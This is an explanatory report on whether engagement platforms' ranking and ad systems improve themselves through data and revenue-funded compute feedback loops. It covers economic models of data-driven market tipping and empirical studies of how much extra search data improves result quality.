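# Do engagement platforms strengthen their own algorithms? Evidence on the data and compute feedback loops

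## How user attention pays for training

An engagement platform is an online service that earns money, mostly from advertising, in proportion to the time and attention its users give it. Examples include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. The basic service is free, but users give their attention to advertisements and data about themselves in exchange, according to *Big Data* (2016), an OECD background note for competition officials.

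A platform holds far more posts, videos and ads than anyone could look at, so software has to choose among them. That job falls to the platform's optimiser, the group of machine-learning models that ranks content and selects ads. Engineers train it to raise some measured target, such as time spent, clicks or conversions. (A conversion is an action that an advertiser wants, for instance a purchase or an app installation.)

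User activity supplies the examples from which a platform's models learn, and it brings in advertising revenue, part of which can buy the computers that train them. A better optimiser may then attract more activity, creating a feedback loop. It is an open question whether this loop drives much of a platform's growth or adds only a little to growth from other sources, such as cheaper chips or better engineering.

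### From a scroll to a training example

Meta publishes short descriptions of its ranking systems. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes how Facebook chooses suggested posts, including posts from pages and groups the user may not follow. The system gathers a pool of public posts, collects signals about the posts and the user, predicts how the user would respond to each post, and orders the posts by those predictions.

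The models make many narrow predictions. They estimate how long the user will look at a post, and how likely the user is to like it, share it, screenshot it or join a group. Each estimate uses a record of earlier behaviour. The inputs for predicting sharing include a list of the posts the user has shared in the past 180 days. The inputs for predicting viewing time include the number of seconds the user spent on earlier posts, broken down by topic.

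The user's response then tests the model's prediction. Suppose the model estimated a 30% chance that a certain user would watch a football clip to the end, and the user did. The platform stores that outcome with the information the model had when it made the estimate, and together they form a training example. Training on it shifts the model's parameters so that similar clips get a higher estimate for similar users. A skip after one second is just as useful for training, but it lowers those estimates.

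*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, turns user actions into training data. One stream of messages carries the actions and another carries the features, meaning the model's inputs. A program matches the two by a key unique to each request and writes out training examples. A person may take days to buy a product, so the system keeps unmatched features on disk in the meantime. Because non-responses far outnumber responses, the engineers train on only a sample of the non-responses and then correct the model's probabilities for the distortion. Training machines read the examples as they arrive and send changed parameters to the live service every few minutes.

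Platforms train on new data quickly because people's interests shift, and a model that learned from last month's behaviour gets worse at predicting today's. Liu and colleagues delete the parameters for users and videos that have gone inactive. Some of the new data therefore only replaces old data that has lost its value, so a platform can log an enormous amount of behaviour each day without improving its predictions.

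Recent industrial papers describe a similar training routine. In *Rec-Distill* (2026), models train first on stored batches and then on a continuous stream of new interactions, under tight limits on training cost. *DIET* (2026) adds that successive versions inherit parameters from earlier ones, and that larger models and more data have consistently improved results. It also reports that testing new designs is increasingly expensive, because engineers usually have to retrain each one on a large stretch of past logs to judge it reliably. Platforms therefore need money for computing as well as data.

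### How attention becomes revenue

Platforms choose ads by a similar process of prediction, but they also consider bids. When a space opens in a user's feed, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers whose chosen audience includes that user. The highest bid does not always win. Instagram says on its help pages that the winning score is based on the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants) and a rating of the ad's quality.

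In a hypothetical example, a furniture shop bids $10 for a purchase, and the model predicts a 1% chance that the user will buy, so showing the ad is worth 10 cents. A game maker bids $4 for an installation, and the model predicts a 4% chance that the user will install the game, so showing that ad is worth 16 cents. Leaving ad quality aside, the game maker wins the space. But if the true chance of installation is only 1%, the platform has chosen an ad worth 4 cents over one worth 10. Better predictions avoid such mistakes and raise the value of the space without taking more of the user's time.

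Advertisers can pay for impressions (single showings of an ad), clicks or other actions, as Facebook explains in its developer documentation. Whatever the billing unit, ad revenue equals impressions multiplied by the average price per ad. Impressions increase when people spend more time on the service, when more people join, or when the platform shows ads more often. The price tends to increase when each impression yields more conversions, because an advertiser who sells more per impression can afford to bid more. How much of that gain reaches the platform depends on how hard advertisers compete and whether they can increase their budgets.

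On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, divided revenue into engagement and how effectively the company monetises it. Impressions had grown 14% in a year and the average ad price 12%, which together account for the 27% growth in ad revenue. Li also named changes in the number of ads shown, the wider economy and exchange rates among the causes, so these figures do not measure better ranking alone.

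Platforms can build commercial value into the training itself. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that picks ads for live shopping streams at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its training weights each logged example by the product of three numbers, which reflect how far the user went after seeing the ad, the user's long-term value to advertisers, and the revenue expected from the impression. An order or a click on the shopping cart counts for more than a brief visit. A purchase by a lucrative customer therefore shapes the model more than a brief visit from someone who rarely buys, so the model is trained towards commercial value rather than attention alone.

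### The data loop and the money loop

In the data loop, a better optimiser shows people more of what they will watch, so they stay longer or come back more often. The platform logs their additional responses and trains its models on them. The models then predict better, which attracts more activity.

The money loop starts from the same improvement but works through revenue. Longer sessions create more room for ads, and better matching makes each ad worth more, so revenue rises. The platform spends part of this revenue on ranking compute, the computing power that trains and runs the optimiser. With more compute, engineers can use larger models, feed in longer user histories or score more candidate posts for each request. These changes improve predictions, which raises revenue again.

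Both loops lose resources to other uses. Revenue can go to shareholders, salaries or unrelated projects, and compute can go to things other than ranking. Mark Zuckerberg said on the same Meta call that a substantial amount of the company's compute goes to training models so that it can be a leading AI laboratory. Data and compute can also grow for reasons outside the loops. Li said that outside capital supplements Meta's own cash flow in paying for infrastructure, so compute can expand before the revenue to pay for it arrives. She also described training on longer sequences of each user's past behaviour, which gives the models more data even if nobody spends more time on the service.

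The idea came from competition law. Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, credit the "data feedback loop" hypothesis to Nathan Newman and summarise it as a self-reinforcing cycle between a firm's success and the amount of data it controls. Newman's article, *Search, Antitrust, and the Economics of the Control of User Data* (2014), argued that Google's growing store of personal data, and the value of that data to advertisers, kept new competitors out. Two years later, the OECD note showed a "user feedback loop" and a "monetisation feedback loop" in one diagram, and acknowledged that some of the effects may eventually taper off.

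Others have disagreed about how special the mechanism is. Werbach (2020), in *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, argued that data brings more than ordinary economies of scale because it also produces better machine-learning models, and that the usual antitrust remedies are poorly suited to this effect. Marco Iansiti, a management scholar writing in Antitrust Chronicle's *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (2021), countered that such arguments mostly fail to reflect the value of data in practice, which depends on many factors besides volume. A diagram of the feedback loop cannot settle the disagreement, because the same diagram fits both weak and runaway feedback.

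### Loop gain

In a small model, each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The values in the right-hand column are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Symbol | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Rise in optimiser quality when data grows 1% | 0.05% |
| κ | Rise in optimiser quality when ranking compute grows 1% | 0.05% |
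| λ | Rise in user activity when quality improves 1% | 0.5% |
| μ | Rise in revenue per unit of activity when quality improves 1% | 1% |
| φ | Rise in ranking compute when revenue grows 1% | 1% |

Suppose that an engineer has a good idea and the optimiser improves by 1%. Activity rises by λ%. If data grows in proportion to activity, data also rises by λ%, and quality improves by a further δλ%. That is the data loop. Revenue is activity multiplied by revenue per unit of activity, so it rises by about (λ + μ)%. Ranking compute then rises by φ(λ + μ)%, and quality by κφ(λ + μ)%. That is the money loop. The sum of the two is the loop gain, g, the further improvement that a 1% improvement causes after one trip round both loops:

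g = δλ + κφ(λ + μ)

If g is below 1, each further improvement leads to a smaller one, and the series 1 + g + g² + … adds up to 1/(1 − g). An outside improvement of 1% therefore produces a total improvement of 1/(1 − g)%.

With the invented values, the data loop contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the money loop contributes 0.05 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.075. The total loop gain is 0.10, so the original 1% grows to 1.11%. The first trip around the loops adds 0.10 of the extra 0.11 percentage points.

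"Self-reinforcing" can mean two things. In the weak sense, g only has to be above 0, so that the loops amplify improvements that come from outside. At g = 0.5 they double an outside improvement, and at 0.9 they multiply it by ten. In the strong sense, g is 1 or more, so each round brings at least as much improvement as the one before, and growth continues without further help from engineers or chip makers. For g to reach 1 in the invented case, with the other values unchanged, δ and κ would both have to be 0.5. Doubling the data would then improve quality by 41%, compared with 3.5% at an elasticity of 0.05.

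In practice, the elasticities may change as a platform grows, so a young service could have a much higher g than a mature one. Quality also has no natural unit, so one researcher may measure prediction error and another clicks. The choice doesn't affect g as long as every elasticity uses the same measure. On a scale where every improvement looks twice as large in percentage terms, δ and κ double while λ and μ halve, so the products stay the same. But if δ comes from a study of prediction error and λ from an experiment on clicks, their product is meaningless until someone works out how to convert one measure into the other.

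### Profit, rivals and self-sustaining growth

People arguing about these loops often conflate three claims: that more compute is profitable, that a platform is gaining on its rivals, and that its optimiser is self-reinforcing in the strong sense. Any one of them can be true without the others.

A company's spending on AI can earn a good return even when its loop gain, g, is close to zero. Suppose a platform has revenue of $100 billion and spends $5 billion on ranking compute. Another 1% of compute costs $50 million. With the same invented elasticities, it improves quality by 0.05%, which raises revenue by 0.075%, or $75 million. The purchase is profitable before any other costs, although g is still only 0.10. In this model, extra compute is worth buying whenever κ(λ + μ) exceeds the share of revenue that the platform spends on it, here 5%. Self-sustaining growth is much harder to achieve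 because it requires g to reach 1.

A platform's advantage over its rivals depends on differences between the firms. With δ at 0.05, an incumbent with a hundred times an entrant's data would have an optimiser about 26% better, other things being equal. With g again at 0.10, that might well be enough to keep the entrant out. Two identical platforms with equally strong loops would improve at the same rate, so neither would gain on the other. The value of λ also depends on whether one counts activity on a single platform or across the industry. When users shift time from one app to another, activity falls on the first and rises on the second, so a single platform can have a higher loop gain than the industry as a whole.

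Steady improvement does not establish a loop either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the price of computing halves every two years, that a platform keeps its ranking budget fixed, and that users and advertisers do not react to better ranking, so λ, μ and g are zero. Ranking compute still doubles every two years, and with κ at 0.05 the optimiser still improves by 3.5% with each doubling. With the loops included and g at 0.10, the improvement is 3.9%. The two cases would be hard to tell apart on a chart of compute and quality. Distinguishing them requires evidence on the separate elasticities, from cases where data, compute or ranking changed for reasons unrelated to the platform's own success.

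## What economic models predict

The loop-gain formula follows one improvement around the loops. A platform's growth over many years also depends on how fast its computers wear out, how fast its data goes stale and how its rivals respond. Economists and computer scientists have built models that include some of these factors. Some predict how good a platform's optimiser can become, while others predict how many users it wins from competitors.

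### Growth from reinvested revenue

The simplest model tracks only ranking compute, K. Each year the platform spends a share s of its revenue on new computers, and a fraction w of the existing ones wears out. Revenue is bK^ε, where b is a constant and ε is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute. If a unit of compute costs one unit of money, then

annual change in K = sbK^ε − wK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate, sbK^(ε−1) − w. The table shows that rate for an invented platform with sb = 0.5 and w = 0.25.

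| ε | Annual growth at K = 1 | at K = 2 | at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 46% | 75% |

With ε at 0.5, doubling compute raises revenue by only 41% but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Growth therefore slows, and it stops at K = 4, where the whole budget goes on replacements. For any ε below 1, compute likewise settles at (sb/w)^(1/(1−ε)).

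At exactly 1, revenue grows as fast as replacement costs, and growth is exponential if investment exceeds depreciation. If w were 0.6, the platform would shrink by 10% a year.

Growth accelerates when ε is above 1. With ε at 1.5, the equation reaches infinite compute after about five and a half years. This only means that ε cannot stay that high, since no company's revenue can outgrow the whole economy. The same platform would shrink if it started below a minimum size of K = 0.25, because its revenue would not cover the cost of replacements.

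The exponent ε combines the elasticities behind the loop gain, g. An extra 1% of compute improves quality by κ%, the data loop enlarges that to κ/(1 − δλ)%, and revenue rises by (λ + μ) times as much:

ε = κ(λ + μ)/(1 − δλ)

The loops multiply growth from outside the loops by 1/(1 − ε). When the platform spends a fixed share of revenue on compute, ε is below 1 exactly when g is below 1. The invented values from the first section give an ε of about 0.08. If the price of computing halves every two years, feedback this weak shortens the eventual doubling time of the platform's ranking compute from 24 months to 22.

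The analysis above treats ε as a constant, but ε might be high when a platform is small and fall as it grows. A model of data shows how that could happen.

### Rising and falling returns to data

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2024) assumes that firms use data to forecast. In each period, a firm chooses how to produce its good, and the good's quality depends on how close that choice is to an ideal that drifts at random. For a platform, the choice could be which posts to show, and the ideal could be what people currently want to see. The firm never observes the ideal directly, but each transaction gives it a noisy clue, so a firm that produces more also learns more.

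Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge, Ω, by the precision of its forecast, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error. Leaving aside data that firms buy from each other, knowledge evolves as

next period's Ω = 1/(ρ²/Ω + σ²) + n/v

The first term is what remains of old knowledge after the ideal has moved. Here ρ measures how persistent the ideal is, and σ² is the variance of its random movement. The second term is new knowledge from n data points, each with noise of variance v.

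In the accumulation equation, computers lose the same fraction of their value every year, but the fraction of knowledge that a firm loses each period, 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω), rises with Ω. If ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, a firm with Ω at 10 loses 9% of its knowledge per period, a firm at 100 loses half, and a firm at 1,000 loses 91%. With these values, no more than 100 units survive into the next period, however much the firm knows today. A very well-informed platform therefore needs a great deal of new data to maintain its stock of knowledge.

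The feedback can be strong when a firm has little data. Better forecasts raise quality, which makes each unit more profitable, so the firm produces more and collects more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that under certain conditions a new firm's knowledge follows an S-shaped path, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. These conditions include sharply diminishing returns to capital, a high enough price for the product and low costs of adjusting to new data. For other parameter values, growth never accelerates because diminishing returns outweigh the feedback from the start.

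A firm on the slow part of the curve can stay small for a long time because it sells little and therefore learns little. It may accept losses to collect data, which Farboodi and Veldkamp compare with Amazon's loss of $2.8 billion before it became profitable. They similarly explain free apps as barter, with users providing data in exchange for the app. A firm grows most slowly if it enters after its rivals have accumulated a lot of data, because good products are by then plentiful and cheap. When all firms start with little data, high prices encourage each to produce more and learn faster.

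In the long run, more data can reduce forecast error only to a certain level, because even a firm that knew the current ideal exactly would face random events that no data could predict. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that data can sustain growth by itself only if perfect forecasts would make output unlimited and nothing relevant remains unpredictable. Neither condition is plausible for an engagement platform. What someone watches next depends partly on events the platform never logs, and even with perfect forecasts, that person could not watch for more than 24 hours a day. In the accumulation equation, this corresponds to an ε that may exceed 1 for a time but must eventually fall below it.

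Farboodi and Veldkamp allow one exception, in which firms use data for research. A good forecast can then add permanently to quality instead of setting its level for one period, and growth can continue. For example, a platform's log of this week's popular clips soon loses its value, but if engineers use it to discover a better model design, the design remains useful. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore recommend measuring research data separately, though they add that the argument depends on whether transaction data can lead to such discoveries at all.

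Farboodi and Veldkamp's main model leaves out two things that matter for platforms. It has no separate stock of ranking compute, so it describes the data loop but not the money loop. Its firms are also too small to affect one another individually. In an extension, each firm's use of data reduces the quality that others can offer, as when one company's better marketing draws away another's customers. In the extreme case, these losses cancel all the gains, and average quality is the same as if no firm had data. Each firm still has the same incentive to use data, because it ignores the harm to other firms.

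### When data tips a market

Firms large enough to watch each other may also change how much they invest. In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) model two firms that repeatedly decide how much to spend on innovation. Their central assumption is that improving quality by a given amount costs a firm less when it has more user data. In the 2017 discussion paper of the same title, they describe this data as an inseparable by-product of using the service, so the firm with more users automatically gets more of it.

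A data advantage can help the leading platform extend its lead. Suppose two platforms could each earn an extra $10 million in revenue from an improvement. The one with 60% of users can make it for $8 million, but its rival has less data and would have to spend $12 million. Only the leader invests, so more users move to it and the gap in costs widens before the next decision.

Prüfer and Schottmüller conclude that such markets tip, or move towards monopoly, "under very mild conditions". Once a market has tipped, neither the dominant firm nor its competitor has much incentive to innovate. The data loop gives one firm the whole market and that firm's progress then slows, which is almost the opposite of runaway improvement. Prüfer and Schottmüller also show that a dominant firm can sometimes carry its advantage into a connected market and start what they call a domino effect. The 2017 version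 of *Competing with Big Data* adds that competitors can avoid tipping by sharing their user information.

The theorem gives the direction of movement but not its speed. A platform whose innovation costs fall by half when its data doubles would presumably pull ahead much sooner than one whose costs fall by 1%, so the practical importance of tipping depends on how much costs fall as data grows, which would have to be measured.

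Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright look more closely at what a firm learns. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from different customers, from within-user learning, in which it learns from one customer's repeated use. A simple way to write the difference is to let the quality that user i receives be

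qᵢ = f(D) + h(dᵢ)

where D is everyone's data and dᵢ is that user's own history.

If f is large, an incumbent can offer even a new user a better service than an entrant can. That creates a data network effect, because each user's activity improves the service for others. If h is large instead, an entrant can compete on equal terms for someone who has never used either service. But a person with five years of history on the incumbent's app would lose h(dᵢ) by leaving, so the incumbent keeps its existing users.

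Feed ranking uses both kinds of learning. Facebook keeps a record of what each user has shared and interprets it with a model trained on data from many people. The mix affects how the data loop responds to growth. If a platform doubles its users and each behaves as before, D doubles but every dᵢ stays the same. Within-user learning improves only when people spend longer on the service or stay with it for more years.

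In an earlier version of the research, *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) compare this with learning-by-doing, in which a factory's costs fall as its workers gain experience. They point out that data instead raises what customers are willing to pay, that a firm can tailor the improvement to each customer, and that the product can improve while a customer is still using it. The last difference makes expectations matter, because someone who expects a service to keep getting better may choose it over a rival that is equally good today.

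The incumbent's advantage also depends on the shape of the learning curve. If the curve rises steeply and then flattens, an entrant can reach the flat part with a modest number of users, and the incumbent's extra data adds little. If the curve is still rising at the incumbent's scale, its advantage persists. An entrant may also have a steeper curve than the incumbent because it learns more from each observation.

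In *Data-enabled learning* (2021), an article published by the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright use this analysis to criticise common claims about data. Each new telephone owner directly makes other people's telephones more useful, but one user's data helps others only if the firm can learn something from it that applies to them. Hagiu and Wright argue that treating the two effects as equivalent leads to exaggerated claims of lock-in. In a passage in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu more bluntly calls the belief in an unbeatable cycle of customers and data "usually wrong".

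### Small advantages under competition

*Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian, 2017), which Varian wrote while he was at Google, also discusses decreasing marginal returns to data. Basic statistics gives a reason to expect them. Suppose a platform wants to estimate how often people click on a post, and the true rate is 10%. The typical sampling error is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 views, 0.15 with 40,000, and 0.075 with 160,000. Halving the error takes four times as much data, so an incumbent's latest million views improve its predictions far less than its first million did. By this argument, the data loop should weaken as a platform grows, and a smaller rival should be able to come close in quality.

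Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) reply in *Competing Bandits* that Varian and others consider learning in isolation. When firms compete, a small difference in quality can determine which firm gets the next user, and therefore the next piece of data.

Their model uses the multi-armed bandit, a standard machine learning problem in which a player chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and learns only about the one it picks. In the simulations, two firms choose among ten options, each a different version of the service. Users arrive one at a time, usually 2,000 in all. Each goes to the firm with the higher average satisfaction among its 100 most recent users, and only that firm sees how satisfied the new user is.

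Aridor and colleagues compare three learning algorithms. The greedy algorithm always picks the option that looks best so far. The second does the same, except that it tries a random option 5% of the time. The most advanced, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a payoff for each option from its current probability estimates and picks the option with the highest draw, so it experiments mostly with options that might be the best.

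In one set of runs, an incumbent served 200 users before its competitor entered. When both firms used Thompson sampling, the entrant won only 0.3% of the later users. Some of the incumbent's advantage came from reputation, so the researchers repeated the runs without counting its early satisfaction scores. With only a data advantage, the incumbent still held the entrant to about 1%, whereas two such firms starting together would each expect half. The entrant's best response was to switch to the greedy algorithm, which raised its share to 15%.

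The value of the incumbent's head start depended on which algorithm it used to collect data. When both firms used the greedy algorithm, the entrant won 33% of users despite the incumbent's extra data. Thompson sampling gathered more useful information than the greedy algorithm from the same number of users. The amount of data a platform holds is therefore a poor guide to its advantage unless one also knows how the platform collected it.

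*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which first reported the simulations, also describes a "death spiral" in which a firm that experiments gives some users worse service, loses reputation, and then has fewer users to learn from. In the later paper's runs where the firms started at the same time with only 20 practice users each, Thompson sampling won 31% of the market against the greedy algorithm, although it performs better in the long run without competition. In at least half of those runs, one firm took every user from the beginning.

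These results depend heavily on how users choose. In the basic simulation, everyone picks the firm with the better score, even if the difference is tiny, and the loser stops learning. Aridor and colleagues also tried a version in which 10% of users choose at random. Thompson sampling's share against the greedy algorithm then rose from 43% after 2,000 users to 76% after 10,000, while without random users it stayed near 30%. Many people divide their time among several social apps, so a platform that falls slightly behind would still receive data, and the lock-in should be weaker than in the harshest simulations.

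Varian's point and the reply to it are compatible. Diminishing returns limit how good the optimiser becomes, even where competition turns a small difference in quality into a large difference in market share. Each of the ten options in the bandit model has a fixed average payoff, so the winning firm can do no better than find the best one and stay with it. In one group of simulated problems, the best option satisfies users 70% of the time, so even a firm that captures the entire market cannot exceed that rate.

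The bandit model also assumes that all users have the same tastes. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021) relax that assumption in *Competing AI*, which simulates several prediction models competing for a stream of different users. Each user's data goes to the model that the user selects. A model that happens to start out slightly better for one group attracts more of that group's members, collects more data on them and improves further for them.

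The feedback then divides the market. With four competing models and five classes of hand posture to recognise, each model came to specialise in one or two classes. The models were less accurate on the general population than when they received random samples of users, but users who could tell which model suited them got better predictions. For one type of model, the quality users experienced peaked at 16 competitors, because with more competitors each had too little data. A platform might therefore dominate one audience through its data loop and remain weak with another.

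### A threshold between oligopoly and monopoly

A recent preprint on large language models tries to calculate when a data loop will tip a market. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model a few companies that sell access to their models. They treat a model's capability as a form of capital that a company builds from compute and data. Its data stock, D, changes according to

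annual change in D = ηQ − μD

where Q is the amount of use the company's model gets, η is the rate at which use becomes good training data, and μ is the rate at which data loses value. Customers favour more capable models. At the chosen settings, with four equal companies, a 1% gain in capability raises a company's market share by about 1.9%, which brings more data and further gains.

Zhang and Zhang simulate this market for different values of η/μ, which they call flywheel intensity. One of the four companies starts with 10% more data than the others. Below a ratio of about 1.5, its lead fades and all four end up with equal shares. Above that, the lead grows until the company has a monopoly. This makes sense because an early advantage lasts only if new data arrives fast enough to replace what becomes obsolete.

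The figure of 1.5 is much less secure. Zhang and Zhang derive the following condition for the market to become unstable:

(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Here N is the number of companies, θ is customers' sensitivity to capability, and γ(1 − α) measures how much data contributes to capability. Zhang and Zhang treat δ₂, a penalty for falling behind the leader, as a stabilising force. Their proof assumes a steady data stock, so D equals ηQ/μ and the first factor is always 1. The ratio η/μ cancels out, so the condition cannot produce a threshold for it. They present their baseline as stable, but its values give 1.58 on the left side of the condition and 0.6 on the right, which would make the market unstable.

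The penalty is also a problem because, in the paper's simulations, it speeds up the decline of companies that have fallen behind, which pushes the market towards monopoly. The threshold of 1.5 therefore rests on the simulation alone. It also depends on the units in which the model measures data and use, so nobody could compare it directly with a figure from TikTok or Facebook.

Unlike the other models, the preprint combines compute and data in one equation. Zhang and Zhang assume that each is of limited use without the other. With their settings and equal starting amounts in the model's units, unlimited extra compute could raise the output of new capability only about 16-fold if data stayed fixed. If platforms resemble this, the money loop would weaken unless the data loop kept up. Zhang and Zhang also assume that doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.5, on the grounds that economic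 value rises faster than technical performance. This assumption is important because it implies an exponent above 1, which makes growth explosive in the accumulation equation. The evidence for it consists of claims about sudden gains in language models' abilities, and none of it concerns feeds or advertising.

The stability result is about each company's position relative to the industry average. The model's technological frontier advances by 10% a year because of outside factors, whether four companies survive or one.

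### Market share and absolute strength

The models make predictions about different things, and each prediction turns on something that researchers could in principle measure.

| Model | Outcome it concerns | Quantity that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation equation | Absolute strength: whether growth fades, continues or accelerates | ε, the elasticity of revenue with respect to ranking compute |
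| Farboodi and Veldkamp | Absolute strength: possible early acceleration, then a plateau | How much more data reduces forecast error, and how close that error is to its floor |
| Prüfer and Schottmüller | Market share: tipping to one firm | How much user data lowers the cost of a given improvement |
| Hagiu and Wright | Market share: an advantage with all users or only with existing ones | How much a user gains from other people's data, compared with their own history |
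| Aridor and colleagues | Market share: amplification of a small lead | How strongly users shift towards a slightly better service |
| Zhang and Zhang | Market share: oligopoly or monopoly | How fast use produces valuable training data, relative to how fast that data decays |

Prüfer and Schottmüller's model also predicts that innovation slows after the market tips, which affects the algorithm's absolute strength. Researchers can test this by comparing the dominant firm's spending on improvements before and after its rivals decline.

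A high value in one of the market-share rows does not mean that ε is close to 1. Users might leave a platform over a 1% difference in quality even if a 1% increase in its compute improves quality by only a few hundredths of a per cent. Taking users from rivals raises a platform's own ε above the industry's, but this source of growth ends when no rivals are left.

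## Experiments on the value of more user data

Most of the models in the previous section depend on how much a platform's predictions improve with more data. Researchers have found useful cases in web search, online news and shopping where the data varied and little else did. These services only partly resemble a social feed.

Data can grow in breadth, by covering more people, or in depth, by recording more about each person. Breadth corresponds to Hagiu and Wright's across-user learning, and depth to their within-user learning. Data also loses value as it ages.

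### Common and rare searches

A search engine learns from clicks. If most people who type a query ignore the first link and choose the third, the engine can move the third link up for the next person. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) measures how click data affected the quality of results at Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. On one night in April 2020, Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1% of its records to all of them, without changing its algorithm. The researchers paid people to rate the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without telling them which search engine the results came from.

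For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and their ratings were similar to Google's. Results for rare queries were worse, and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

The difference comes from how often people repeat a query. Users of Cliqz's software typed each of the most common 0.2% of queries about 72 times a week on average, and each of the rarest 75% about once. With 72 searches a week, an engine soon has enough clicks to identify the link people want, and further clicks seldom change the order. For a query typed once a week, a single click can add a lot of information. The equivalent of a rare query on a video app might be a clip that only a few dozen people have watched.

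Rare queries also account for a large share of searches. In the Cliqz study, the two rarest of the five query groups averaged at most 1.2 searches a week per query but together made up 74% of the traffic, partly because the sample of users was small. On Bing, queries that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year accounted for about 39% of searches, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). As a platform grows, some of its rare queries or other items become common, and extra data on them is then worth little.

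The Cliqz experiment only removed data, so it could not show how good Cliqz's results would have been with Google's records. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023) suggested in the discussion paper of the same title that Cliqz could have matched Google with those records. The 2025 version calls this an open question.

Klein and colleagues think their method understates the value of data, because an engine with fewer records would also have a worse-trained algorithm and noisier click counts. However, they multiplied each link's click count by the share of data kept and rounded down, so a link with a single recorded click lost it even at the 90% level. Random deletion would have preserved nine in ten of those clicks. For the rarest queries, some of the improvement between 90% and 100% of the data could therefore come from rounding.

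### The curve in Bing's logs

Allcott and colleagues estimated the same relationship at Bing, a much larger search engine. They took 43,991 queries for which Bing had no record in the previous year and tracked their click-through rate over the next year. Click-through rate here means the proportion of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

A query's click-through rate can change for reasons unrelated to data. When a news story breaks, early searchers may click to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date, which they can see without clicking. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in clicks they could trace to a change in the top result. This approach assumes that more data affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

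In the study, each doubling of searches raised the click-through rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If Bing had Google's data, its rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Bing has about 11% of the market in the study's model, so adding Google's searches would multiply its data by nine. A 5.5% improvement from nine times the data implies that δ, the elasticity of quality with respect to data, is about 0.025. The slope of the fitted curve at Bing's current size gives a slightly higher value, 0.036. Both are below the 0.05 assumed in the loop-gain example.

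The Bing estimate is probably compatible with the plateau for popular queries at Cliqz. On that estimate, the click-through rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of the data, so it never goes completely flat. But going from 20% to 100% of the data would add only about one percentage point, which people scoring results from 1 to 7 would probably not notice.

The Bing estimate comes entirely from new queries, few of which ever became popular, so applying it to common queries requires extrapolation. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. But the estimate agrees fairly well with a 2017 study by He and colleagues of several hundred billion searches on two large search engines. In that study, going from 300 to 1,900 searches for a query raised the click-through rate by about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points on the Bing curve.

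He et al. argued that small gains like these can matter a great deal. As Klein et al. recount the argument, both large search engines had click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries. If a new company could reach 60% with standard technology, companies would compete over the remaining 10 points, and an improvement of 2% to 3% would cover 20% to 30% of that range. This argument concerns market share and does not change δ.

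### Longer records of each user

Cliqz protected its users' privacy and gave everyone the same results for a query. Most engagement platforms personalise their results, so the amount of data they have on each user matters too. Schaefer and Sapi studied how this interacts with the amount of data from other users, using logs from Yahoo's search engine for 32 days in July and August 2010. The logs covered about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 keywords.

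Suppose 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal. A search engine with no data about individual users can only learn to rank the car first for everyone. If it also has their search histories, it can learn that people who chose the animal had often searched for zoos, and rank the animal first for the next person who has done so. The same number of clicks is more useful when the engine can link them to users' past searches.

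Schaefer and Sapi found this pattern in how quickly search results improved. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top link, and compared the success rate in the first 100 searches for each keyword with the rate in the last 100. Among keywords that started with a 25% success rate and received 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when the searchers had long histories on Yahoo, and by about 4.8 points when they had short ones. In a later article, *Complementarities in learning from data*, they describe data on users and data on keywords as complements, each making the other more valuable. A platform that gains users and keeps each of them longer would therefore improve faster than the separate effects suggest.

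The study was observational, however, and people who use a search engine heavily may differ from others in what they look for or how they phrase it. The logs also covered only a month, so Schaefer and Sapi had to infer how much Yahoo already knew about each keyword. They did this partly by dropping keywords whose popularity changed sharply from day to day, since one month is a poor guide to earlier months for such keywords. The estimated benefit of long histories grew as they tightened this filter, as one would expect if the effect were real and poor estimates of Yahoo's prior knowledge had been hiding it.

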